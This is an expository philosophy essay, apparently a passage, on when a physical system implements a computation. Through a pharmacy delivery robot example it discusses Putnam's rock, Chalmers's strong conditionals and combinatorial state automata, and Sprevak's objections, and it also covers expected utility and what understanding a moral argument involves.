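# When a physical system computes, when it acts as an agent, and when it understands a moral argument

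## What do computing, acting and understanding a moral argument each involve?

A system computes when it moves from one state to another according to rules. It acts as an agent when it selects actions based on what they are likely to bring about and how much those results matter. To understand a moral argument is to grasp why certain facts make an act right or wrong. People ascribe all three to machines, and it is easy to confuse them. Scholars have mostly studied them separately: computation in mathematics and the philosophy of mind, agency in decision theory, and moral argument in ethics.

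One example will run through everything that follows. A delivery robot works for a small-town pharmacy that also sells groceries. It weighs crates as staff load them and keeps a running total. It chooses between routes using estimates of the traffic. On Monday evening it sends the local clinic a message: the medicine will come first tomorrow. On Tuesday morning the dispatcher tells it, "You promised the medicine would come first, so you ought to deliver it first." (Whether a robot can promise anything is itself open to doubt. Suppose for now that the message counts.)

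### States and rules

Mathematicians specify a computation without mentioning any machine. The simplest specification is a finite-state automaton (FSA), which consists of a finite list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each. Here is one with two states.

A → B, B → A

Started in A, it runs ABABAB without end. An automaton with four states can be just as plain:

0 → 1, 1 → 2, 2 → 3, 3 → 0

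An automaton without inputs has very little structure. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, points out that it can only follow a single path from wherever it starts, and that the path ends in a loop. With inputs, it can follow different paths from the same state, because the next state depends on both the current state and the input. Chalmers writes the rule for each transition as (I, S) → (S′, O), meaning that input I in state S leads to new state S′ and output O.

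Block (1996), in *What is Functionalism?*, describes a two-state machine that tracks whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. It starts in state S1.

| Input | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | output "Odd", go to S2 | output "Even", go to S1 |

Three 1s in a row produce the outputs "Odd", "Even", "Odd". If the input is 1 at every step and we ignore the outputs, this machine is the A/B automaton with different names for its states.

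The four-state automaton becomes more useful in the same way. If each of the robot's crates weighs either 1 or 2 kilograms, the state is the weight left over after the last full 4 kilograms, and the automaton outputs 1 whenever the total reaches or passes another multiple of 4.

| State | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | go to 1, output 0 | go to 2, output 0 |
| 1 | go to 2, output 0 | go to 3, output 0 |
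| 2 | go to 3, output 0 | go to 0, output 1 |
| 3 | go to 0, output 1 | go to 1, output 1 |

Starting from state 0, the automaton receives crates of 2, 1 and 2 kilograms. It moves to state 2, then to 3, then to 1 with an output of 1. The output represents one full 4 kilograms and the final state represents the 1 kilogram left over, so the total is 5 kilograms. The path now branches, since state 2 leads to 3 or to 0 depending on the crate's weight.

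Richer formalisms exist, such as the Turing machine, which also follows a finite list of instructions but reads and writes symbols on a tape that never runs out. Finite automata are enough for most of what follows.

### Implementation

The contents of these tables are abstract, while the robot is a physical object with a weight and a temperature. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it performs. The problem of computational implementation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls it, is to explain how a concrete thing can stand in this relation to a piece of mathematics.

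Most accounts of computing begin with an implementation mapping, which assigns physical states to formal ones. In the robot's memory chip, one pattern of charge might count as state 2 and another as state 3. The mapping works if the arrival of a 1-kilogram crate changes the first pattern to the second, and if the chip also follows the other entries in the table. Chalmers expresses the central idea by saying that causal relations among the physical states must mirror the formal relations among the automaton's states. Accounts differ on how much this match must include.

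A physical system doesn't implement a computation just because a computer can model it. Engineers can simulate a river, perhaps very accurately, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it doesn't follow that the river is computing anything.

One program can run on different hardware because implementation concerns the pattern of states, not the material. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block shows this with a circuit that adds two digits, each 0 or 1. Both digits go to each of two components called gates. An exclusive-or gate outputs 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match, which gives the right-hand digit of the sum. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both digits are 1, which gives the left-hand digit, the carry. So 1 and 0 yield 01, and 1 and 1 yield 10, which is two in binary.

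Block then describes two versions of the AND gate. In the electrical version, two closed switches complete a circuit, and an electromagnet pulls a third switch shut. In the other version, a cat on a leash watches two caged mice. If both mice get out to where the cat can see them, the cat strains hard enough to lift the gate of a third mouse, which reaches its cheese. If only one gets out, the gate stays down. If a fed mouse stands for 1 and a hungry mouse for 0, the animals form an AND gate just as the switches do. A working adder could be built this way, though it would be slow.

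Two systems with working parts can always give the same answers and still perform different computations. Block compares two multipliers that both take and return decimal numbers. One converts the numbers to binary, multiplies them and converts the result back, while the other works in decimal throughout. Their answers never differ, but their computations do. Simple gates are an exception, because only their inputs and outputs matter to the computational description, so two gates that always give the same outputs for the same inputs perform the same computation.

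### Minds as computations

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that what makes something a particular mental state is its causal role, meaning what causes it and what other states and behaviour it causes. Block uses the odd/even machine to explain the view. To be in S1 is just to be in the first of two states that are related to each other, to the input and to the outputs as the table specifies. A machine made of gears could be in that state, and so could one made of transistors. In a toy theory that Block openly mocks, pain is likewise the state that is caused by sitting on a tack and that in turn causes anxiety and an "ouch".

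Computational functionalism adds that the relevant causal roles are computational. On this view, to have a mind is to implement the right computation. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle quotes a slogan often used for this idea: "the mind is to the brain as the program is to the hardware."

One can hold that computations in the brain explain how people see, speak and plan without holding that anything that performs those computations would have a mind. According to Chalmers, the ambitions of artificial intelligence rest on the stronger claim that, for some class of automata, implementing any one of them is enough to have a mind.

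The bolder claim depends heavily on what implementation is. It replaces the question "does this thing have a mind?" with "does this thing implement one of those computations?", which is no clearer than the idea of implementation itself. If the conditions for implementation are too easy to meet, minds are everywhere; the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a rock implements every finite-state automaton. If implementation depends on how an observer chooses to describe a system, then so does having a mind, which few people will accept about their own. The modest position also needs an account of implementation, since nobody can test whether the brain performs a given computation without knowing what would count as performing it. Kersten (2026), in *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini’s The Physical Signature of Computation*, a review of a book on the subject, warns that it is harder than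 one would expect to justify what seems obvious, that laptops and brains compute and buckets of water don't.

### Beliefs, utilities and a choice of route

The robot's load total is the same whether or not anyone needs the medicine, but its choice of route is supposed to depend on what is likely to happen on each road and how much the result matters.

Decision theorists represent both with numbers. A belief becomes a probability between 0 and 1, a measure of how confident the agent is. A utility measures how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

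$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. According to expected utility theory, the agent should choose the act with the highest total.

Suppose the robot can take the ring road, which always takes 40 minutes, or the bridge, which is quick when open but requires a long detour when closed. The robot estimates a 0.6 probability that the bridge is closed.

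| | Bridge closed (0.6) | Bridge open (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 40 minutes, utility 5 | 40 minutes, utility 5 | 5 |
| Bridge | 90 minutes, utility 0 | 20 minutes, utility 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

The robot chooses the ring road because its expected value is 5, while the bridge's is 4. If a traffic report raised the probability that the bridge is open above one half, the robot would choose the bridge instead, even though its values would be the same.

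Changing the utilities can also reverse the recommendation, even if the ranking of the outcomes stays the same. The numbers in the table come from an umbrella example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, which then replaces 10, 5 and 0 with 8, 4 and 2. Twenty minutes is still best and ninety still worst, but the ring road now scores 4 and the bridge 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the robot should risk the bridge. The recommendation therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. The choice of zero point and unit makes no difference, because adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never alters the recommendation.

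Utility in this sense need not be pleasure or self-interest. A person who would rather give money to charity than spend it on dinner has a utility function that reflects this, and the robot's could rank the clinic's needs first or last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the orthodox theory as a minimal account of rationality, which covers whether an agent's attitudes fit together but doesn't cover which values are appropriate. A robot that preferred medicine to arrive late, and planned its routes well to that end, would fully satisfy the theory.

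Assigning such numbers to the robot also does not show that it has them, because the table might fit its choices even if nothing inside the robot corresponds to a belief or a preference.

### Verdicts, reasons and arguments

The dispatcher's sentence contains a verdict and a reason. A moral verdict is a judgement about what someone ought to do or whether an act is right: the robot ought to deliver the medicine first. A moral reason is a consideration that counts morally for or against an act. Here it is the promise. A moral argument presents reasons as grounds for a verdict, and the dispatcher's, written out in full, would run something like this:

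1. You promised the clinic that the medicine would come first.
2. Whoever promises to do something ought to do it, unless the other party releases them or something weightier stands against it.
3. The clinic has not released you, and nothing weightier stands against it.
4. So you ought to deliver the medicine first.

The dispatcher stated only the first line and the last. A listener who knows what promising is can supply the middle.

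The same verdict can rest on different reasons. Perhaps a patient at the clinic urgently needs the medicine. That is also a moral reason, but it is separate from the robot's promise, because the patient could recover overnight while the promise still holds, or the clinic could release the robot from its promise while the patient is still ill. Or perhaps the clinic is the pharmacy's best-paying customer, which is a reason to go there first but not much of a moral one.

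Someone can also accept the reason but reject the verdict. Suppose a man across town can't breathe, and only the robot can bring him oxygen in time. His life matters more than the promise, but the promise still counts, so the clinic is owed a warning and probably an apology.

"You ought to take the ring road" is advice about how to achieve a goal, so it no longer applies if the robot has no interest in arriving early. But people ordinarily take "you ought to keep your promise" to apply even to someone who has lost interest in the clinic.

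### Three questions about one robot

If the scale and the adding chip were taken out of the robot and left on a bench, they would still add, so they would still compute. But they would not be acting, because they would select nothing, and changing what happens as a result of a total of 5 kilograms would not make them show a different total.

Suppose the robot has its chip back and really does choose its routes by probability and utility, and that its engineers have also written a crude message handler. When a message contains the name of an item and the word "first", the handler adds 10 to the utility of delivering that item early. The dispatcher's message triggers this rule, and the robot sets off for the clinic. It has acted, and it has done what the dispatcher argued it ought to do.

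It would have done the same on hearing "the medicine was first on yesterday's list." Suppose the dispatcher calls back a minute later and says, "The clinic has released you from your promise, and tomorrow would suit them better." This message doesn't contain the word "first," so the utility doesn't change and the robot drives on. A person who had followed the argument would see that its third line is now false and that the argument no longer supports its conclusion. The dispatcher's words caused the robot's action, but the promise played no part in it as a reason. Many philosophers of reasoning would add the taking condition, which requires a reasoner to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of that.

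Better engineers could write a handler that copes with releases, and then one that copes with emergencies. The definitions of computation and expected utility cannot determine at what point, if any, this becomes understanding.

Answering no to one of these questions does not automatically mean answering no to the others either. Someone who denies that the brain is a computer can still hold that people act and understand arguments.

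Computational functionalism holds that performing the right computation is enough for having a mind. Nobody supposes that adding crates is the right computation, so a functionalist need not derive the later answers from the first. But the functionalist does believe that exactly which computation the whole robot performs determines whether it has a mind, and this can be true only if there is a fact about which computation it performs.

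## Does every physical object implement every computation?

The least demanding account of implementation requires only that some mapping fits what the system does. Philosophers call this the simple mapping account. As Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, states it, a physical system P implements a computational model M if and only if:

1. there is a way to group P's detailed physical states into types, and a function that assigns those types to states of M;
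2. whenever P is in a type assigned to m₁, and M's rule is m₁ → m₂, P goes into a type assigned to m₂.

The robot's memory chip easily passes this test. Its temperature and charge vary slightly from moment to moment, so engineers treat thousands of these physical conditions as meaning "2 kilograms left over".

In *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, Schweizer (2019) defends the account because it adds nothing to the mathematics of computation. The account allows transistors, gears and Block's cats and mice to run the same program. But it also places no limit on which physical states can be grouped together, which leads to the triviality problem, the worry that almost every system implements almost every computation.

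### A pail and a wall

In the 1970s, Ian Hinckfuss imagined a pail of water sitting in the sun. He suggested that the pail has the same functional organisation as a human being if we sort the water's states in a suitable way.

Similarly, Searle later claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run any program.

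Searle gave no proof, but Jack Copeland supplied one in 1996. Scheutz's *Do Walls Compute After All?* describes it. We run WordStar on a real computer and record the contents of each register (a small slot that holds data) at every step. We then choose a part of the wall for each register and label that part, moment by moment, with the register's recorded contents. Under these labels, the wall goes through the same states as the computer.

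Copeland didn't think this made the wall a word processor. The real computer had done all the computing, and the labels were written afterwards. They also covered only the period of the recording, and didn't show what the wall would have done if the typist had pressed a different key.

Curtis-Trudel gives a more general argument that uses only the number of states. If an object has as many types of state as the automaton, one can pair them off and assign the automaton's transitions to the object's states. But the object may not make those transitions, and the second clause of the simple mapping account concerns which state the object enters next. Putnam's argument avoids this problem because it starts from the order in which an object's states actually occur.

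### Putnam's rock

Putnam published his argument in 1988, in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*. We can illustrate it with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and the automaton A → B, B → A. We divide the time into seven one-minute intervals. During the first minute, the rock passes through many total states, each of which is its complete physical condition at an instant. We call the set of these states s₁, the set for the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₇.

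If we assign s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ to A, and s₂, s₄ and s₆ to B, then the rock has run the sequence ABABABA.

The same method works for the four-state automaton 0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 0 if we group the same seven minutes differently.

| Minute starting | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval state | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Two-state automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
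| Four-state automaton | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Putnam needs to assume that the rock is never in the same total state twice. If it were in the same state at 12:00:30 and 12:01:30, that state would belong to both s₁ and s₂, so the mapping would inconsistently count it as both A and B. Putnam calls this assumption the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior. He defends it by arguing that every ordinary object is exposed to light and gravity from some natural clock, so something about it is always new. Chalmers suspects that such influences might sometimes cancel out, but he accepts the principle for the sake of argument, since it would still be a problem if only objects that never repeat a state implemented every computation.

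Chalmers doesn't rely on the common first objection that the groups are arbitrary because s₁ and s₃ share nothing except their odd positions in a list. If having a mind is an objective matter, this objection requires an objective line between natural and unnatural groups, and he doubts that a suitable one exists. He also rejects the objection that Putnam's states change with time. Putnam uses time only to pick out the states. Once picked out, s₃ is a set of physical conditions, and the rock could in principle be in one of them at another time.

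Putnam proves that if the simple mapping account is correct, any object whose total state never recurs implements every inputless automaton over any period. He doesn't prove that the account is correct, and his construction doesn't specify what the rock would have done if it had started to rain at 12:03.

### What triviality would cost

If the result stood, it would damage much more than the philosophy of mind. Curtis-Trudel points out that computational explanations depend on contrasts. To sort n items, a laptop needs a number of steps roughly proportional to n² with selection sort, and to n log n with mergesort. For a thousand items, that is about a million steps against ten thousand, ignoring constant factors. We explain the laptop's slowness by saying that it runs selection sort and not mergesort, but this explains nothing if it runs both. We couldn't predict the delivery robot's route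 from the route-finding program it implements either, because it would also implement programs that choose other routes.

Shagrir adds in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that if every physical object implemented every computation, computer scientists would be wasting their time looking for faster algorithms to run on machines, because any rock would already be running them.

According to the simple mapping account, if the human mind has a program, Hinckfuss's pail implements it too. To conclude that the pail has a mind, we must also assume, as computational functionalists do, that implementing the program is enough for having one.

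Schweizer would keep the simple mapping account and give up the belief that the right computation is sufficient for a mind. A pail of water doesn't learn languages or plan its day, so a computational theory of the mind has nothing to explain about it, whatever its molecules can be mapped to. This is a reasonable way to protect cognitive science, but anyone who keeps that belief must set stricter conditions for implementing a computation, as most of Putnam's critics have tried to do.

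### What the rock would have done

Chalmers argues that Putnam's rock doesn't satisfy the conditionals that implementing a computation requires. Whenever the rock was in group A during those seven minutes, it went into group B, but that only describes what happened. Chalmers requires a strong conditional: if the rock were in group A, however it got there, it would go into group B.

The rock's actual transitions don't meet this standard. Suppose a cloud had covered the sun just before 12:03, while the rock was still in A. The rock would have cooled a little, and its new condition might have fallen outside all of Putnam's groups, in which case it would have left A without entering B.

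Putnam did try to show that the rock's being in A causes it to go into B. He argued that a being with unlimited mathematical ability could calculate the rock's later states from its present state and the conditions at its surface from then on. But those later conditions include the effects of the cloud. Chalmers objects that the argument can't show the transition is reliable, because it assumes in advance everything that might have disturbed it.

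States that the rock never visits are a separate problem. Take this automaton:

A → B, B → A, C → D, D → C

Started in A, it alternates between A and B for ever, just as the simpler one does. But its table also specifies what it would do if started in C, and nothing in Putnam's grouping corresponds to C or D. We could choose some conditions that the rock was never in and call them C, but there is no reason to expect that the rock would go from them to anything we had called D. (If we ask only for a true report, "whenever the rock was in C, it went into D" is true for the silly reason that it was never in C.)

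Putnam has therefore matched only a single run of the automaton, not the automaton itself. Similarly, a till receipt shows what one customer paid for milk and bread but not the price of eggs.

Chalmers rewrites the definition to deal with both problems. The mapping must now cover every formal state. For every transition P → Q in the automaton's table, if the system is in a state that maps to P, this must cause it to go into a state that maps to Q.

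Putnam had anticipated this kind of objection. He replied that claims about what would have happened otherwise depend on which imaginary situations are most similar to the real one, and that similarity is even vaguer than implementation. Chalmers answers that his conditionals don't involve similarity. They require the transition to occur in all, or nearly all, of the situations in which the system is in the first state. In the same way, a law of nature such as gravity must hold generally, not only between 12:00 and 12:07 today.

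### A clock and a dial

Strong conditionals exclude Putnam's rock as he described it. Chalmers then shows that they are surprisingly easy to satisfy.

Suppose the object has two parts, a clock and a dial. Chalmers defines a clock as anything that reliably goes through a sequence of different states whatever is happening around it. A dial has as many positions as we like and stays wherever it is put. In a rock, a pattern of radioactive decay might serve as the clock, and marks on the rock could serve as the dial.

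In the physical state [i,j], the clock is at step i and the dial is at position j. If the object starts in [1,1], it goes to [2,1], then to [3,1], and so on. If it starts in [1,2], it goes to [2,2], then to [3,2], and so on.

Now consider the automaton with the two separate loops, and suppose that the dial is in fact at position 1. We assign [1,1] to A and follow the automaton's rule, so [2,1] is B and [3,1] is A. This sequence never reaches C, so we use the second dial position, assigning [1,2] to C and following the rule again.

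| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

The object is in state A whenever it is in any cell of the table marked A, and likewise for the other letters. If someone turns the dial to 2 while the clock is at 3, the object is in [3,2], which is C. When the clock advances and the dial stays at 2, the object moves to [4,2], which is D, as the automaton requires. The weather makes no difference, because by definition it doesn't affect the clock. If the automaton had another state, E, that neither row reached, we would start a third row at [1,3].

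The proof works for any inputless automaton, because we can keep adding rows until every state has appeared. It has a small gap, since it doesn't specify which state the object enters after the clock's final step. Chalmers closes the gap by assuming that the clock has infinitely many states, which he thinks is probably true of most continuous physical systems.

This result is slightly weaker than Putnam's because it applies only to objects with a clock and a dial. But it is harder to dismiss, because such an object would have followed the rule from any starting state. The objection that Putnam's rock merely happened to follow the sequence therefore doesn't apply to it.

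Chalmers thinks the result shows that inputless automata are the wrong kind of description for a mind, not that rocks have minds. Such automata can only go through fixed sequences of states that end in loops. A wind-up toy or a videotape of a person's life could go through the same sequence of states as the person, but it lacks the capacity to have gone differently if something else had happened to it. Even people who are blind, deaf and paralysed have this capacity, he argues, because their brains would respond if something stimulated the visual cortex directly.

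### Automata that respond to inputs

A clock can't implement the robot's load counter. When the counter is in state 2, a 1-kilogram crate takes it to state 3 and a 2-kilogram crate takes it to state 0. A clock goes to the same next state whichever crate arrives, and that state can't count as both 3 and 0.

Putnam accepted that his theorem doesn't extend to every object once automata have inputs and outputs. A rock, for example, can't receive or send messages. He claimed instead that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements the automaton, whatever happens inside it.

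This depends on limiting what may count as an input. Without such a limit, Scheutz argues, every ordinary object counts as running every finite automaton, even one with inputs. He treats the conditions at an object's boundary as its inputs, and labels these conditions and the object's interior states step by step so that the labels always match the automaton's table. Most people would say that sunlight on a wall doesn't count as typing the letter Q, and we can agree with them for the rest of the argument.

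With the inputs and outputs fixed, Putnam's argument still fails because it considers only the inputs that the system actually receives. Chalmers again repairs it, this time by replacing the clock with an input memory, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, such as a list of everything received so far.

Suppose a device keeps a list of the crates loaded onto it. We write [1; 2, 1] for the state in which its dial is at 1 and it has received a 2-kilogram crate followed by a 1-kilogram crate. To find the corresponding state of the load counter, we start the counter at 0 and give it the same crates.

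| Physical state | State of the load counter |
|---|---|
| [1] | 0 |
| [1; 2] | 2 |
| [1; 2, 1] | 3 |
| [1; 2, 1, 2] | 1 |
| [1; 2, 2] | 0 |

If the device is in [1; 2] and a 1-kilogram crate arrives, it goes into [1; 2, 1], which corresponds to state 3 of the counter. If a 2-kilogram crate arrives, it goes into [1; 2, 2], which corresponds to state 0. Two different histories never lead to the same physical state, so the conflict that made the clock fail can't arise. The dial isn't needed here, since the counter can reach all four of its states from 0. For an automaton with states that can't be reached from the starting state, the dial is still needed, as before.

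The device must also give the same outputs as the load counter for any crates that might arrive. A bare list gives no outputs, so it isn't a load counter. But any device with the right outputs, an input memory and a dial implements the load counter and every other finite automaton with the same input-output behaviour.

### The machine that always outputs zero

Chalmers describes two machines that produce identical outputs for every input. One outputs 0 at every step. The other does a long calculation to find out whether the number it receives is prime, but it also outputs 0 at every step, including the last, whether or not the number is prime.

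Nobody would say that the simple machine tests for primes, but with a dial and a notepad that records its inputs, it implements a prime tester. If the tester divides by 2, then by 3, and so on, the mapping assigns "9" followed by two blank steps on the notepad to the state in which the tester has just found that 3 divides 9, and "7" followed by two blank steps to the state in which it has found that 3 doesn't divide 7. Every strong conditional holds, and the outputs are right because they are always 0.

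The notepad does no division, and anyone writing out the mapping would have to do the dividing themselves. Copeland made a similar complaint about the wall, where a computer somewhere else had done the computing. But the notepad changes in the right way even for numbers that nobody has entered yet, which the wall's labels couldn't guarantee for the wall.

In 1996 Chalmers considered excluding the notepad because it has no effect on what the machine does, but he wasn't sure that this would work. The difficulty is that the calculation in the genuine prime tester makes no difference to the output either. According to Shagrir, Chalmers later added a requirement that the memory and the dial be causally connected to the outputs. This would exclude the notepad, but it would also seem to exclude the real calculation, at least when the output is always 0.

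### Back to behaviourism

Behaviourists hold that to have a mind is just to be disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalists hoped to improve on this view. Shagrir explains in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that they could say two beings with the same behaviour might still differ mentally because different algorithms connect their inputs to their outputs. Block's binary and decimal multipliers, for example, use different algorithms to produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

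The input memory threatens to erase the difference between systems that behave alike but work differently inside. Suppose two people would respond identically to everything that could ever happen to them, but their brains work quite differently. If each carries a dial and a video camera that serves as the input memory, then on Chalmers's construction each implements every finite automaton that fits their shared behaviour. If implementing an automaton of this kind is what gives a person a mind, the two must be mentally alike. Functionalists who accept this can still say that people without cameras might differ, but it is implausible that carrying a camera settles whether two people have the same thoughts.

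Chalmers also gives an argument that doesn't involve cameras. It uses a theorem that any two finite automata with the same input-output behaviour implement a common simpler automaton with that behaviour. (For the prime tester, the simpler automaton has a single state and always outputs 0.) The argument adds the plausible principle that if a simpler automaton is enough to produce a system's behaviour, the system's mental properties come from that automaton and any extra structure is irrelevant. It follows that any two systems with the same behaviour have the same mental properties. A functionalist who wants to avoid this conclusion must reject either the principle or the idea that finite automata of this kind are the basis of minds.

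The two arguments show that functionalism offers almost nothing beyond behaviourism if it identifies the organisation of a mind with a finite automaton whose states have no parts. They don't establish that behaviourism is true. They also don't imply that a rock is intelligent, since a rock doesn't behave like a person.

### The giant lookup table

Block had already described a system that has the right behaviour but does almost no internal processing. It uses a vast table, arranged as a branching tree, that lists an output for every possible series of inputs. For each new input, the system follows the matching branch and produces the output listed there.

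A table for the robot's crates would need one branch for each possible sequence of weights. For sequences of twenty crates this is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576 branches, while the load counter's rule has only eight entries. The table never performs addition, but its position in the tree records every crate so far, so it already contains an input memory. If the table lists the right outputs, it implements the load counter.

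The same reasoning applies to a table that lists what a person might say or do in response to every possible history. If implementing some finite automaton were enough for having a mind, a table with the same behaviour would have a mind too, because it would implement that automaton. The table would need a dial if some of the automaton's states can't be reached from the start.

Any table that could exist in our world is finite, so the strong conditionals fail at the outer edge of the tree, where there is no next branch to follow. Chalmers is unsure whether this disqualifies the table. He notes that people also stop responding to inputs eventually, and he already finds it troubling that even an infinite table would be as conscious as we are.

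A functionalist can still deny that the table has a mind, but must then say what it lacks. Chalmers thinks the problem comes from using automata whose states have no parts, because a whole list of crates can then stand for state 3 even if no part of the list has its own role. He therefore uses combinatorial state automata, whose states have several components, and requires each component to correspond to a separate part of the physical system.

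## Do causal requirements settle which computation a system performs?

Chalmers writes the state of a combinatorial state automaton (CSA) as a list of components, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]. Each component can take a limited number of values. The automaton's rule gives each component's next value, which may depend on the input and the current values of all the components. The squares on a Turing machine's tape and the digits of a binary number are examples of components.

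Suppose the delivery robot also counts its crates in binary, using a fours digit, a twos digit and a ones digit. After three crates it is in state [0, 1, 1]. The next crate takes it to [1, 0, 0], which is four. After seven crates it starts again from [0, 0, 0]. When a crate arrives:

- the ones digit always changes;
- the twos digit changes if the ones digit was 1;
- the fours digit changes if the other two digits were both 1.

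On Chalmers's account, a physical system implements a CSA if it meets three conditions:

1. The system divides into parts, one for each component, and each part occupies its own physical region.
2. A mapping assigns the physical states of each part to the values of its component, and does the same for inputs and outputs.
3. Every transition in the automaton's table has a matching strong conditional. If the parts were in states that map to the first formal state, and the system received the matching input, this would cause the parts to enter states that map to the next formal state, and the system to give the right output.

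### Three notepads

A notepad that records every input can stand in for any finite automaton with the right outputs, at least if it has a dial. We can try the same approach on the crate counter, ignoring its outputs, by using three notepads, one for each digit. Every notepad gets a mark whenever a crate arrives.

After three crates, each notepad has three marks and the counter should be in state [0, 1, 1], so we count three marks as 0 on the first notepad and as 1 on the other two. After four crates, the counter should be in state [1, 0, 0], so we count four marks as 1 on the first notepad and 0 on the other two. This works as long as crates keep arriving and nobody touches the notepads.

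But the third condition covers every combination of values, however it comes about. Suppose two crates have arrived and someone adds a third mark to the first notepad. Three marks still count as 0, so the device is still in [0, 1, 0], which represents two. Then another crate arrives.

| | Fours notepad | Twos notepad | Ones notepad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crate | 3 marks, counts as 0 | 2 marks, counts as 1 | 2 marks, counts as 0 | 2 |
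| After the crate | 4 marks, counts as 1 | 3 marks, counts as 1 | 3 marks, counts as 1 | 7 |

The device has gone from two to seven. In a real counter, the fours digit depends on the other two digits, but in this device nothing on the second or third notepad affects the first.

This result depends on the requirement of separate regions. Without it, a single notepad would be enough. We could define the twos digit as 1 whenever the number of marks on the notepad is 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11 and so on, and define the other digits in the same way. All three "components" would then be facts about the same notepad rather than separate parts of the device. Chalmers points out that the conditions for implementing a CSA would then reduce to those for an ordinary finite automaton.

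### How fast the conditions multiply

An automaton with n components, each with k possible values, has kⁿ possible states, and each state needs at least one strong conditional. Three binary digits have 8 states, ten have 1,024, and a hundred have more than 10³⁰.

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) considers a CSA with a thousand components, each with ten possible values. It has at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ conditionals, each of which specifies one result out of at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. The chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would satisfy them all is less than one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰) raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

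That number is the chance that one mapping, chosen in advance, will happen to fit. It is less decisive than it looks because Putnam chose his mapping afterwards, from a great many possible ones.

Chalmers has a better argument, which is that a false implementation would have to grow enormously. The three notepads failed because each recorded only its own past. To fix this, we could make every notepad copy the contents of all three at each step, along with the new crate. Every notepad would then record the whole previous state, including any tampering, and a mapping could always assign it the right digit. But the records would triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. If the automaton had as many components as a brain, the device would be larger than the universe by the time it had matched a fraction of a second of the brain's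 activity.

So no rock or wall we will ever encounter implements a complex CSA in this way. Chalmers admits that his definition would still count the impossibly large device as an implementation, and he thinks it shouldn't. He suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition, but leaves open how to state this requirement precisely.

### Sprevak's three charges

Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, argues that Chalmers's account isn't general enough, leaves the mapping relation unexplained, and doesn't stop the triviality arguments.

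Chalmers claims that we can rewrite any other kind of computing machine as a CSA. To rewrite a Turing machine, we make one component for its head, which reads and writes, and one for each square of its tape. Sprevak agrees that the resulting CSA gives the same answers, but denies that it describes the same method. A Turing machine keeps its data on the tape and its control states in the head, whereas the CSA puts both in one list without distinguishing them. A Turing machine at square 1 must also pass through every square in between to reach square 15,000, while the CSA formalism allows a component to depend directly on a distant one.

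We could add labels to the CSA to mark these differences. Sprevak replies that we would end up rebuilding the Turing machine inside the CSA, and that other formalisms, such as quantum computers or psychologists' models of vision, would need incompatible labels. This seems right, but it shows only that implementing the matching CSA isn't enough for implementing a Turing machine, and it gives us no reason to think that rocks implement either.

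The second charge concerns the mapping itself. If a mapping pairs physical states with mathematical objects, those objects apparently have to exist, which many philosophers deny. And if mappings depended on minds, we couldn't use implementation to explain what minds are. Sprevak accepts that other subjects, including measurement theory, use the same relation. Whatever explains how a number of kilograms applies to a crate will probably work for computation too, so I don't think this is a special problem for Chalmers.

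The third charge is the most serious. Sprevak first shows that the list notation achieves little by itself. We can turn [0, 1, 1] into a single number by using its entries as powers of the first three primes, which gives 2⁰ × 3¹ × 5¹ = 15. In the same way, [1, 0, 0] becomes 2. The crate counter's step from three to four is then 15 → 2, and the CSA has become an ordinary automaton with unstructured states. Nearly everything that distinguishes a CSA from an ordinary automaton must therefore come from the requirement that its components be independent, and Sprevak argues that separate regions are the wrong way to express that requirement.

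Components don't need separate regions, because radio signals at different frequencies can carry different components through the same space. Computers also move data in memory while a program runs, so two components may even swap places. Chalmers had already raised this second problem in 1996. He suggested that such a computer implements a more complicated CSA that includes a record of where everything is stored, and that the relation between this CSA and the original is a matter of pure mathematics.

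According to Sprevak, separate regions are not sufficient either. Each of three neighbouring patches of a rock is an ordinary object exposed to its surroundings, so by Putnam's argument we can map it to any automaton we like. We then treat the conditions along the borders as messages between the patches. With suitable labels, each patch receives the other two patches' digits and moves to the correct value of its own digit, so the three patches together run the crate counter.

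This construction reproduces a run of the counter, but it isn't clear that it implements the counter. Sprevak says that adding strong conditionals is "not hard", but doesn't show how to do it, and the three notepads failed at this step. Putnam's method gives no reason to expect that, if we had put the first patch into a different state at 12:02, its border would have changed in a way that we had already labelled correctly for the second patch.

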